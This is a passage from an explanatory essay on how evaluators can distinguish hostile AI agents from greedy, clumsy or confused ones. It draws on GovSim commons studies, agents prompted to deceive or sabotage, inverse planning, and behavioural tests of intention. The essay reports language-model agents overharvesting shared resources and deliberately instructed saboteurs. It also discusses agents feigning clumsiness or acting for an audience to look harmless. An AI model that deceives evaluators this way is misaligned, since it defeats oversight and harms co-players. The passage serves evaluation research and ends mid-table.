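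An agent can also do something more clearly hostile: send a false value, which halves the revenue from the task when the recipient submits it. The sender neither gains nor loses by this, so repeated false values would be much better evidence of hostility than silence. An evaluator would first have to rule out copying errors, though, because the models write out the values themselves.

### Who can work out a safe catch?

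An agent that overuses a shared resource can look more hostile than one that merely fails to help, because it takes something away from its co-players. But it may have misjudged how much it could safely take, and an evaluator can test that judgement separately.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, did this with GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose their catches, learn what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. The agents can safely catch half the stock each month:

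safe catch per agent = stock ÷ (2 × 5)

When the lake is full, this is 10 tons each. In two other versions with the same mathematics, the agents graze sheep on a pasture or run factories that pollute a river. The best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs.

Piatti and colleagues then gave each model four tests of 150 questions, without other agents. The models had to predict next month's stock, choose a catch for themselves, calculate the safe catch on the assumption that everyone takes the same amount, and calculate it without that assumption. Scores on these tests accounted for 69%, 92%, 76% and 82%, respectively, of the variation between models in how long the resource survived.

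The 92% is the least informative of these figures. The question behind it was how much the model would catch, and any answer up to the safe limit counted as correct, so a greedy model that understood the lake perfectly would also fail. The other three tests do measure skill, but models that are good at arithmetic also tend to be good at much else, such as negotiating, so the correlations don't establish that arithmetic skill preserved the fish stock.

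The results for individual models are more informative. Piatti and colleagues also ran the simulation with a reminder that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and the reminder stated the correct amount. The table gives results for the fishing version.

| Model | Predicts next month's stock | Calculates safe catch | Chooses a safe catch | Months survived | Months with reminder |
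|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 97% | 53% | 12 | 12 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 52% | 9% | 0% | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 16% | 100% | 4% | 1 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 3% | 11% | 1 | 4.4 |

Claude-3 Haiku is a good example of miscalculation. It could rarely work out the safe catch, but when the reminder gave it the number, the fish lasted all year in every run. An agent trying to take as much as possible this month would have ignored the number.

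Llama-3-70B could always calculate the safe catch when asked, yet it emptied the lake in the first month. It was poor at predicting next month's stock, so perhaps it didn't see that the calculation mattered until the reminder pointed it out. On the pasture, it predicted next month's grass correctly 76% of the time and calculated the safe number of sheep 97% of the time, but the grass ran out in the first month even with the reminder. The wording of the task probably explains why the reminder worked on the lake but not on the pasture, since the costs and benefits are the same in both. A stable tendency to take too much doesn't explain the difference, although the model would look greedy if judged on the pasture alone.

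Later work also found that wording matters. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month without the reminder but lasted all 12 months with it. They then kept the mathematics the same but rewrote the game so that housemates had to remove rubbish before it made the house unlivable. In this version, GPT-4o-mini lasted all 12 months without a reminder.

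An explanation from another agent could also be enough to stop an agent from overfishing. When Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the GPT-4o-mini agent caught too much in the first month. In one conversation, a DeepSeek-V3 agent explained the danger and proposed a limit of 10 tons each, and the GPT-4o-mini agent agreed. All runs with this mix lasted 12 months. With three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake collapsed in the first month, before any explanation could help.

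### Knowing better and taking it anyway

A low score on a skill test makes miscalculation a likely explanation. A high score rules out inability, but the agent may still not have used its skill when it mattered.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model share a fund of $120. Each round they take money out, and then what remains doubles, up to the original $120. In one version all four have equal power. In another, one is a "king" that sees what the others take and can then take everything left. GPT-4o-mini answered every question correctly on a test of the sustainable share, and among equals it kept the fund going for 12 rounds in every run. As king, it took an average of 96% of what remained, and the fund never lasted beyond the first round.

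This was bad for the king too, although it looks like greed. All four agents together earned an average of $42, compared with $1,032 when they were equals. Borah also asked the models to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable strategy that paid more over many rounds, and they chose correctly at least 92% of the time. So GPT-4o-mini could recognise the better strategy when asked, but didn't follow it as king. An evaluator could show the king both totals just before it chooses. If it still took nearly everything, ignorance would no longer be a good explanation.

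Newer models can still deplete a resource. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested several in a variant of GovSim. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 10.8 rounds on average and Qwen 3.5 Flash lasted 2.8, even though Sonnet harvested too much more often (a 50.0% overshoot rate, compared with 11.4% for Qwen). The frequency of excessive harvests is therefore a poor guide to how soon a group will fail, and an even poorer guide to what its members want.

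### Agents told to be uncooperative

Some researchers have made agents misbehave on purpose, so that the cause of the damage is known. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) placed one uncooperative agent among three ordinary ones in GovSim and tested six kinds of behaviour: greed, deception, threats, punishment, grabbing resources first, and panic buying. For each, a language model wrote several month-by-month plans, discarded those that broke the rules or didn't fit the behaviour, and chose the best. It then revised the plan after every turn. These revisions should reduce the drift back towards cooperation that weakened the saboteurs in the voting experiment. The groups scored 16.1 out of 100 for system health with revision and 23.0 without it.

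| Model | Months survived, all cooperative | Months survived, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The uncooperative agent clearly made things worse for most models. But the speed of collapse is weak evidence of whether a group contains one. Four cooperative Mistral-7B agents ruined the resource in a month, while GPT-5-mini groups with an uncooperative member lasted six months. An evaluator needs to compare each group with a cooperative group of the same model, as with the matched agents in the orchard.

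Reading the conversations may not separate skill from willingness either. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Kulshreshtha and colleagues also tested language-model detectors, which caught some uncooperative behaviours but largely missed others.

### Why greed is still not hostility

If a fisherman knows what a safe catch would be and empties the lake anyway, a skill test can't show whether he was greedy for the fish or wanted the others to go without.

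Piatti and colleagues created a fairly pure case of greed by adding a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents that had already had three months to agree on fishing limits. The newcomer's instructions were to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the welfare of others. Average survival fell from 9.3 to 6.6 months. In one run, the newcomer first took a large catch, then cut back after the others objected, which is consistent with seeking profit in later months too.

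The greedy agent in Kulshreshtha and colleagues' experiment is a less pure example of greed. Its instructions put personal gain first, but they also include the goal "Deplete the area as quickly as possible for personal benefit", which makes depletion a goal in its own right. Evaluators who use such agents as examples of greed or hostility should therefore read the prompts as well as the labels.

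Of the six behaviours, punishment is by definition the closest to hostility, because the agent deliberately harms others even when doing so also harms itself. Yet it did the least damage to the resource, because the agent cooperated until somebody broke the limit. The resource collapsed fastest when agents were greedy or grabbed resources first. Ranking agents by the damage they do would therefore put the greedy ones above the one that sets out to hurt others.

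Punishment also benefits the punisher. In one plan, the agent takes up to 8 units a month until another agent exceeds the limit, then takes 40 a month for the rest of the game. Taking 40 units both hurts the offender and increases the punisher's own catch, so the record of catches is consistent with either a desire to punish or a desire for gain.

If a trained agent can't answer questions, evaluators can test its skill in a similar way by watching how it acts alone. In an orchard where bare patches never regrow, an agent that strips every patch when alone probably hasn't learned to conserve apples. If it leaves enough apples for the patches to regrow when alone but strips them once a co-player arrives, it has the skill, but the evaluator still has to find out whether it is competing for the apples or trying to starve the co-player.

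## Inferring an agent's goals from its trajectory

An agent's trajectory is the sequence of situations it faced and the action it took in each. To decide between explanations such as greed and hostility, an evaluator can predict what an agent with each goal would do in those situations and check which prediction is closest to what the agent did. This method is called inverse planning because it works backward from actions to a goal.

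### Goals, likelihoods and Bayes' rule

The evaluator begins by listing the goals the agent might have. For Agent D, the list should include gathering apples for itself, helping the co-player, and hindering the co-player. It should also include indifference, meaning that D has no goal involving the apples or the co-player and perhaps just avoids effort, and confusion, meaning that D wants apples but often can't tell which action will get them. Inverse planning ranks only the listed candidates, so if confusion is missing, the evaluator will classify a confused agent as selfish, helpful or hostile.

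Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, wrote helping and hindering as a single formula:

reward = ρ × (the other agent's expected reward) − (cost of the agent's own action)

The weight ρ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer, and its size sets how much the other agent's reward matters compared with the effort of moving. Because the formula has no term for blocking, a hinderer blocks a corridor if doing so lowers the other agent's reward with little effort, and on another map it might push the other agent away from its goal instead. The evaluator also needs a model of the co-player, because an agent can plan to obstruct another only if it can predict the other's movements.

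The next step is to calculate how likely each goal makes the observed actions. Agents don't always choose the best action, so most models assume noisy choice:

P(action, given goal) = e^(β × value of the action) ÷ (the sum of e^(β × value) over all available actions)

The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect, under that goal, if it takes the action and then continues to act sensibly. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks higher-value actions. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and when β is large, it almost always chooses the best action. β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the values, because doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β.

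Finally, the evaluator combines these likelihoods with how common each goal was before the test, using Bayes' rule. For two candidate goals, it is easiest to write the rule in odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (probability of the actions under goal 1 ÷ probability of the actions under goal 2)

### Five blocks in the corridor

Suppose an agent is in the corridor and the co-player is approaching. The agent can move on or stand still. A selfish agent values moving on at 1, because it leads to apples, and standing still at 0.5, because the apples will still be there later. A hostile agent values standing still at 1 and moving on at 0. The agent stands still five times.

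| | β = 2 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a selfish agent stands | 26.9% | 47.5% |
| Chance that a hostile agent stands | 88.1% | 55.0% |
| Odds for hostility from one block | 3.28 to 1 | 1.16 to 1 |
| Odds for hostility from five independent blocks | 377 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

The selfish agent chooses fairly well when β is 2, so it would rarely stand still five times. When β is 0.2, both kinds of agent choose almost at random, so their behaviour hardly depends on their goals.

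These odds still need to be multiplied by the odds before the test. If one agent in a hundred is hostile, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and five blocks raise them to 377 to 99, or a 79% chance of hostility. The verdict changes a great deal with the base rate:

| Hostile agents before the test | Chance of hostility, β = 2 | Chance of hostility, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 2% |
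| 1 in 10 | 98% | 19% |

After the same five blocks, an evaluator can therefore put the chance of hostility at 79% or 2%, depending only on how skilled they think the agent is. If C's true β is 0.2 and the evaluator assumes 2, C's clumsiness will look like hostility. A selfish agent this clumsy would stand still on all five occasions about 2.4% of the time, so an evaluator who tests a few hundred such agents will probably wrongly accuse several of hostility.

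Counting every decision also matters. With β at 2, a selfish agent is 6.1 times as likely as a hostile one to move on, so a single instance of moving on outweighs a single block as evidence. An evaluator who counts only the blocks in a long recording will reach a verdict that the whole recording doesn't support.

In simulations, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) found the same asymmetry. Assuming too high a β led to poor estimates of what a simulated person wanted, while too low a β did much less harm. A high β also concentrated probability on a few possible goals, which made the method very confident whether or not it was right. A low β is the safer assumption if false accusations are the main worry, but the test then needs far more data. With β at 0.2, it would take about 41 independent blocks to reach the odds that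 five blocks give with β at 2.

Including a confused agent among the candidates partly protects against overrating skill. Suppose 1% of agents are hostile, 79% are selfish with a β of 2, and 20% are confused and stand or move on with equal probability. An agent that blocks five times then has a 42% chance of being hostile, a 49% chance of being confused and a 9% chance of being ordinarily selfish. The evidence against selfishness is as strong as before, but much of it now supports confusion.

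### Why the blocks are not independent

Multiplying five factors of 3.28, one for each block, assumes that the agent makes an independent decision each time. Consecutive steps in one episode are rarely independent. An agent that gets stuck at the corridor entrance stays stuck, so a single mistake produces all five blocks. If the five blocks come from one decision, the evidence favors hostility by only 3.28 to 1, and the chance of hostility is only 3%.

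A model can allow for the possibility that an agent is stuck. Suppose that either kind of agent has a 10% chance of being stuck for all five steps and otherwise chooses independently at each step. A selfish agent then stands still throughout about 10% of the time, nearly always because it is stuck, while a hostile agent does so 58% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favor of hostility falls from 377 to about 5.7, and the probability that the agent is hostile falls from 79% to 5%.

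Separate episodes are better, but they may not be independent either. A trained network with a blind spot at the corridor entrance will make the same mistake there in every episode. The co-player can also link the blocks, for example by repeatedly returning to the corridor and putting the agent in the one situation it handles badly. Five blocks in different places, with different co-players, would be much stronger evidence than five at the same entrance.

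### Helping and hindering in a maze

Ullman and colleagues tested their model on short animations of two agents in a maze containing a flower and a tree. The Small agent wanted to reach one of these, but about 40% of its moves failed. The Large agent's moves never failed, and it could push the Small agent. Half of the 24 scenarios also had a boulder that the Large agent could move. Twenty adults watched 96 clips, which showed each scenario from the start to four different stopping points. After each clip, they chose whether the Large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was helping or hindering the Small agent.

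The inverse planning model used a β of 2 and gave the four goals equal prior probability. Its judgements correlated with people's at 0.83. A rival model that used ten visual cues, such as distances and changes in speed, did nearly as well overall, at 0.77, but was poor at telling helping from hindering (0.44, against 0.73 for inverse planning). The cue-based model also transferred poorly, with a correlation of only 0.42 when it was fitted to scenarios without a boulder and tested on those with one.

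In one scenario, the Large agent wanders over both the flower and the tree, so at first it may want either of them. It then steps off the object and into the Small agent's path. This single step was strong evidence of hindering for both people and the model, because the agent left something it might have wanted and achieved nothing except delaying the Small agent. In the orchard, the equivalent would be D leaving a tree full of apples to stand in the corridor, which is much stronger evidence of hindering than D standing there on its way to the tree.

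However, the study measured how closely the model's judgments matched people's, not whether those judgments were correct. It also could not detect clumsiness, because Ullman and colleagues told participants that the agents knew the whole maze, and neither the participants nor the model could answer that the Large agent was lost or had got in the way by accident.

### Weakness, contact and competition

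An agent may fail to help because it isn't strong enough. In *PHASE*, Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021) therefore inferred strength and goals together. They created 500 physics-based animations in which two agents move through rooms, push objects and sometimes help or hinder each other. The agents differ in strength and can see only part of the scene. Because the researchers chose the agents' goals, they could check whether an inference was correct.

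The inverse planner SIMPLE guesses each agent's goal and strength, and whether the agent is helping, hindering or neither. It simulates the scene based on that guess, compares the simulated and real movements, and revises the guess where they differ most. If a weak agent pushes an object that won't budge, a simulation in which the agent is weak and wants to move the object will fit better than one in which the agent doesn't care about the object.

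| | Correct goal | Correct relationship |
|---|---|---|
| People's most common answer | 97% | 99% |
| SIMPLE | 87% | 88% |
| Better neural network on each task | 49% | 77% |

The "adversarial" relationships included both hindering and ordinary competition, such as two agents trying to take one object to different places. An evaluator therefore could not conclude from a perfect score on relationships that a method can tell a rival from a saboteur.

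*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for these cases separately. In competitive scenes, SIMPLE identified the goal only 59% of the time, compared with 76% for the average person, and it often mistook competition for hindering or for unrelated activity. In one scene, two agents each want to move the same blue circle to a different corner, and the green agent eventually steals it. SIMPLE inferred that the green agent mainly wanted to keep the circle away from the other agent's corner, which is the mistake an evaluator has to avoid with D.

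A neural network trained on the animations made the opposite error, often classifying competing agents as collaborators, apparently because two agents pulling on one object move much like two agents carrying it.

Sustained contact makes goals especially hard to infer, because a blocked agent's movements no longer show where it was trying to go. Ying and colleagues note that the movements before contact often reveal the intention. In the orchard, an evaluator should therefore look closely at D's steps before it reaches the corridor. A change of course when the co-player sets off would be more informative than another ten steps of standing still.

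The accuracy figures also depend on how common hostility was in the tests. In PHASE, 192 of the 500 animations were adversarial. Suppose a method is right 88% of the time about both hostile and harmless agents, and only 1% of agents are hostile. Only about 7% of the agents it flags as hostile will be hostile, because there are so many harmless agents that false alarms far outnumber correct detections.

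### Plans that fail

Noisy-choice models treat each mistake as a slip at the moment of acting. An agent that plans badly instead settles on a poor plan and follows it for many steps. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models such agents. They search a limited, random number of possible states, carry out the partial plan they have found, and plan again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer looks for a combination of goals and plans that explains the agent's path so far.

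In one maze, an agent wants one of three gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one run, the agent uses its key on the first door on the way to the blue gem, without noticing that it needs two more keys to reach it. The agent never gets the gem, but the method still infers that it wanted the blue one.

On ten paths, six of which involved wasted effort or failure, the new method's judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with those of eight people, compared with 0.51 for the usual method with noisy choice. When an agent turned back to fetch a forgotten key, people's judgements about its goal changed, and so did the new method's. The usual method's judgements changed more slowly, because it assigns a fairly high probability to an agent undoing its own steps by chance.

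Three quarters of the way along a path, the new method ranked the right gem first 74% of the time, compared with 80% for the usual method, which had the unfair advantage of having seen all the test paths in advance. But the new method gave the right gem a higher probability on average, 0.61 compared with 0.42. When the agents gave up planning sooner than the new method assumed, its accuracy fell from 73% to 53%. Its accuracy was 79% on paths taken by five people, whose way of planning was unknown.

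This approach suits C well, because short-sighted planning explains turning round halfway down the corridor better than random slips do. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested only agents pursuing their own goals, so their results don't show whether the method can tell a failed plan to pick apples from a successful plan to obstruct.

Misjudging the kind of mistakes an agent makes can be worse than misjudging how many it makes. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference methods given the correct model of simulated people's irrationality with a method that always assumed noisy choice. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted agent may walk to a small nearby reward because it can't see a large one further off. Someone who assumes noisy choice would wrongly infer that the agent doesn't much value the large one. An evaluator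 could similarly conclude that C doesn't want the apples beyond the corridor when C can't see them.

One remedy is to let β vary from place to place. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) describes a way to learn a person's weaknesses from some tasks and then use them to infer the same person's goals from new paths. In the orchard, C might have a high β among the trees and a low one in the corridor. The evaluator would have to estimate these values from episodes where C is alone. If a co-player were present, a hostile agent's blocking could make that agent look clumsy in the corridor, and the model would then attribute the blocking to clumsiness.

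### Choosing what to include in the model

The verdict also depends on what else the agent could have done. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, give the example of two people biting from the same burrito. This suggests that they are close, but it is much weaker evidence if they could afford only one. In a video game, the available actions are known, but in everyday situations somebody has to list them. Chen and colleagues used one language-model component to propose alternatives and another to rate how rewarding, effortful and socially risky each would be. A probabilistic model then inferred what the people wanted and how close they were. Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, it captured people's judgements.

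An evaluator could use this approach on language-model agents, although Chen and colleagues tested it only on stories about people. Suppose an agent cancels a team's meeting to get a room. If another suitable room was free, the agent's need for a room doesn't easily explain the cancellation. If every room was taken, an agent determined to do its job might well do the same without any hostility.

Other recent methods search for the right description of the agent as well as its goal. *AutoToM* (2025) proposes a model of what the agent believes and wants, then adjusts it to fit the situation. This could add possibilities that an evaluator forgot, such as D not knowing that the co-player was behind it. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) infers which actions a robot can perform by checking how well each possibility explains the behaviour of the robot and its partner. The partner's behaviour is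 evidence because a partner that knows about a limitation will work around it.

### Agents that act for an audience

An agent that can predict an evaluator's inferences can choose actions to influence them. Chandra, Li and colleagues used this idea to make animations in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023). They took the maze model from *Help or Hinder*, recast the two agents as a robot and a piece of cheese, and had a program search for movements that would lead a viewer to a chosen conclusion. In one study, viewers were nine times as likely to recognise the characters' relationship from these movements as from movements in which each character simply pursued its goal efficiently.

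The program could also mislead viewers. In one animation, the robot seems to help the cheese by pushing it towards a pink tile, then keeps pushing and traps it against the wall. Viewers also couldn't tell hindering from self-interest when one hindering robot simply followed its best plan, because it blocked the cheese by sitting on a green tile that it might have wanted for itself.

An agent in a test would have less control than this program, which could also choose the starting positions and decide when the cheese's moves failed. Still, if D always carried an apple while standing in the corridor, an interest in apples would be harder to rule out with inverse planning. The method assumes that agents act to achieve their goals in the orchard, and an agent that also wants to look harmless breaks this assumption.

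### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an evaluator could not infer D's goal even from knowing exactly what D would do in every possible situation. The paper is about inferring what people want, but its argument applies to any agent.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides an agent into two parts. The reward function R specifies what the agent wants, and the planner p, which captures the agent's skill and biases, turns R into a policy π = p(R). The evaluator knows π and wants to recover R. Without some assumption about the planner, the evaluator can't rule out any reward function, because the planner might ignore R and produce π whatever the agent wants.

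The usual response to having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then describe three very simple explanations that fit any policy:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always produces π.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
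- The agent gets −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and it always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Adding a few lines to a program for π is enough to produce any of these three explanations. No explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π, because running its planner on its reward function produces π. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be, but none usefully describes what the agent wants.

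The evaluator could exclude these three by hand, but a more troublesome explanation would remain. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p that responds to each reward function as p would respond to its opposite. Then:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Reversing both parts leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. D might be a skilled agent that wants the co-player to lose apples, or an agent that wants the co-player to thrive but always does the opposite of what would help. Both explanations predict the same actions in every orchard, so collecting more trajectories won't tell them apart.

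The result about reversal holds in any programming language that can express the reversal briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the three trivial ones, since it has to specify every bias and its strength. This conjecture matters less here, because the reversed explanation is enough for an evaluator to confuse hostility with incompetence.

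Both explanations of D predict that it will block the corridor. An evaluator who only needs that prediction can ignore the theorem, just as physicists can ignore the fact that two cancelling minus signs could be added to their laws. But the explanations make different predictions about what would happen if D became more skilled. An inept well-wisher would start to help, while an obstructer would do more damage. An evaluator deciding whether to give D more training therefore needs to know which explanation is right.

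People often agree when they judge each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they act, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. For example, nobody seriously considers that an agent that always does harm might be trying to help and failing every time, because it would need to know exactly what helps in order to avoid it so reliably. This is a good reason to reject that explanation, but it is the evaluator's assumption about how minds work and doesn't come from the data.

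### What an evaluator can add

An evaluator of artificial agents usually has more to go on than behaviour, and each extra source of information comes with its own assumption.

The evaluator may know the training reward, which can change the estimate. If the developers rewarded D only for its own apples, hostility for its own sake becomes less likely. If they rewarded it for the co-player's losses, one in a hundred is far too low a base rate. Both inferences assume that the agent learned to want what its training rewarded, but it might have learned to want something that usually accompanied the reward, such as keeping others away from the trees. A reward for apples also doesn't rule out harm as a means of getting them, as the beam-firing agents in Gathering showed. Language models go through several kinds of training, so there may be no single reward to consult.

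An evaluator could also measure the agent's skill separately. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that knowing both the planner and the policy is enough to deduce the reward, if we ignore preferences that could never affect any action. In the corridor example, the evaluator could estimate β by testing the agent alone. A selfish agent with a β of 2 moves on 73% of the time, while one with a β of 0.2 moves on 52% of the time.

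But to treat these percentages as a measure of skill, the evaluator has to assume that the agent wants apples when it is alone. An agent that doesn't care about apples, or that feigns clumsiness, would seem to have a low β, so its later blocks would look innocent. The evaluator also has to assume that the agent's skill when alone carries over to situations with a co-player.

Evaluators may also be able to inspect how the agent makes its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has an excellent hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and be relying on the strength of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be taking his confident manner as a sign that he has an even better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action here. If Alice were a program, evaluators could check whether it estimates her chances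 from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" actually represents that. The numbers inside a neural network have no such labels, so researchers have to establish what they represent before using them as evidence.

The last option is to run new experiments, such as widening the corridor so that standing in it no longer obstructs anyone. A selfish agent should keep picking apples, while a hostile one should stop standing there or find another way to interfere. No such experiment can rule out an agent that means well but is perfectly inept, because it would do whatever the hostile agent does in the new orchard too. The evaluator therefore has to assume in advance that the agent is at least somewhat competent at getting what it wants. Comparing the two orchards also requires assuming that widening the corridor doesn't change the agent's goal.

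## Changing the situation to test whether harm was the aim

Besides widening the corridor, an evaluator can build a wall that shuts the co-player out. An agent that stands in the corridor to keep the co-player out has no reason to stay once the wall is there. Recent formal definitions of intention use the same idea.

### Two definitions of intention

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the rough rule that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. In the paper's example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Louis wouldn't plant the bomb if it couldn't affect Rufus, so he intends to kill Rufus. He would still plant it if it couldn't affect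 Sibella, so her death is a side effect.

The rough rule fails if Louis wants both of them dead. If he knew that Rufus was about to die of a heart attack, he would still plant the bomb for Sibella, and the other way round, so the rule implies that he intends neither death. The full definition therefore considers sets of outcomes. An agent intends to affect an outcome if the outcome belongs to a set with two properties:

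- Fixing the whole set at the values the agent's action would produce makes some alternative action at least as good for the agent.
- Fixing any smaller part of the set leaves the original action strictly better.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this definition. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its policy if, for some alternative policy,

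average reward of the actual policy ≤ average reward of the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

An outcome is "guaranteed" if it is the same as it would have been under the actual policy. As before, the set of guaranteed outcomes must be as small as possible, and so must the set of circumstances in which they are guaranteed. The second requirement matters when luck can produce the same result as effort. Suppose a recommender system earns reward when a user watches videos, and earns the most when the user falls asleep with the app running. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that an agent intends the best possible value of whatever it is trying to affect, so the recommender would intend only for the user to fall asleep, although it can't influence that. Under the newer definition, it intends the watching that it causes.

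Under the definition, the answer depends on why Agent D is standing in the corridor. The numbers in the table are D's rewards relative to leaving the corridor under normal conditions.

| D's reason for standing there | Stand | Leave | Leave, with the co-player shut out anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants the co-player to lose apples | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| It wants the apples the co-player would pick | 1 | 0 | 3 |
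| It earns a reward for standing there | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, D would rather leave if something else kept the co-player out, so it intends to keep the co-player out. Keeping the co-player out is an end in itself in the first row and a way to get more apples in the second. In the third row, D would stand there anyway, so the co-player's loss is a side effect.

Agent C stops by mistake and gets fewer apples as a result. Leaving would have been better for C even with no outcomes guaranteed, so the smallest set of outcomes that would need guaranteeing is empty, and C intends no outcome by stopping. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's separate condition for actions, an agent intends an action only if it had an alternative and no alternative had a higher expected payoff.

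These answers depend on how the evaluator describes the outcomes. In one version of the trolley problem, a person diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops before reaching five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person intends to hit him but not to kill him, since the impact is what stops the trolley. If the model has a variable only for the death, the person intends the death. Similarly, a D that wants more apples intends to keep the co-player out, but perhaps doesn't intend it to go short. An agent that cancels a meeting to get the room could escape blame the same way. Evaluators can prevent this by deciding before the test which event, such as the exclusion or the cancellation, counts as the harm.

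Whether a result counts as intended also depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay.

### A wall in the orchard

An evaluator usually can't read an agent's rewards, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. An agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when somebody guarantees that outcome, again with the smallest possible set.

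In the orchard, the evaluator puts up a wall that keeps the co-player out of the corridor but still lets the agent use it. The co-player can still walk up to the wall and get as close to the agent as before. The table gives the share of steps each agent spends standing in the corridor.

| | Co-player approaching | Co-player elsewhere | Co-player approaching, but walled off |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 30% | 30% | 30% |
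| D | 60% | 9% | 9% |

We would expect D's drop to 9% if it had been standing there to keep the co-player out. C's behavior does not change, which suggests that the co-player's loss did not influence its stops.

Ward and colleagues apply the same reasoning to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs to the right and collects a coin at the end of the level. An agent trained only on levels like this still ran to the end when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. An agent trained with the coin in many different places did change course, which suggests that it had been trying to get the coin.

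The behavioural definition provably agrees with the reward-based one if the agent behaves optimally after every possible change and switches policy only when it gains by switching. Trained agents rarely meet either condition. When the conditions don't hold, any system that reacts to the wall could seem to have intended the loss, so an evaluator has to consider other reasons for the reaction.

A lack of reaction is also hard to interpret. Suppose D stands in the corridor to keep out two co-players. If the evaluator walls off only one of them, D will stay to block the other, just as Louis would still plant his bomb for Sibella, so the evaluator has to wall off both. Ward and colleagues concede that checking every combination is infeasible when there are many outcomes.

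The evaluator can also prevent the loss by letting the co-player walk through D. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses a relevant legal test, under which people intend an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it. If D gives up on the corridor and starts stripping whichever tree the co-player is heading for, it is behaving as if its first method had failed. The paper also argues that intent doesn't require planning. An agent may have learned in training that an action makes a result more likely, and now choose that action more often for that reason, although the paper acknowledges that calling this a belief may be a stretch.

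### What selectivity shows and what can imitate it

Even before the evaluator builds a wall, D is 6.7 times as likely to stand in the corridor when the co-player is approaching as when it is not. Measuring only total time in the corridor could miss this pattern. If the co-player is approaching on 41% of steps, D stands in the corridor on 30% of all steps, the same as C. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to test agents, argues for tests like these, which examine actions and their context as well as outcomes.

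Selectivity shows that D's behaviour depends on the co-player, which is evidence against random clumsiness. But a fault in collision avoidance could produce the same figures. If D froze whenever anything came within three cells, it would stand still in the corridor mostly when the co-player approached, even though the freezing had nothing to do with the co-player's apples.

The wall can expose this fault only if the co-player still comes close. If the wall kept the co-player ten cells away, the fault would never trigger, and D would drop to 9% even if it had never aimed to cause harm. A more complex fault is harder to detect, because an agent that freezes when it predicts a collision would also stop freezing once a wall made collisions impossible. Separating these explanations takes several experiments. One replaces the co-player with a cart that moves in the same way but never picks apples.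 Another instantly replaces every apple the co-player picks, so that its picking leaves D with no fewer apples.

| How often D should stand in the corridor | Wall | Cart | Apples replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
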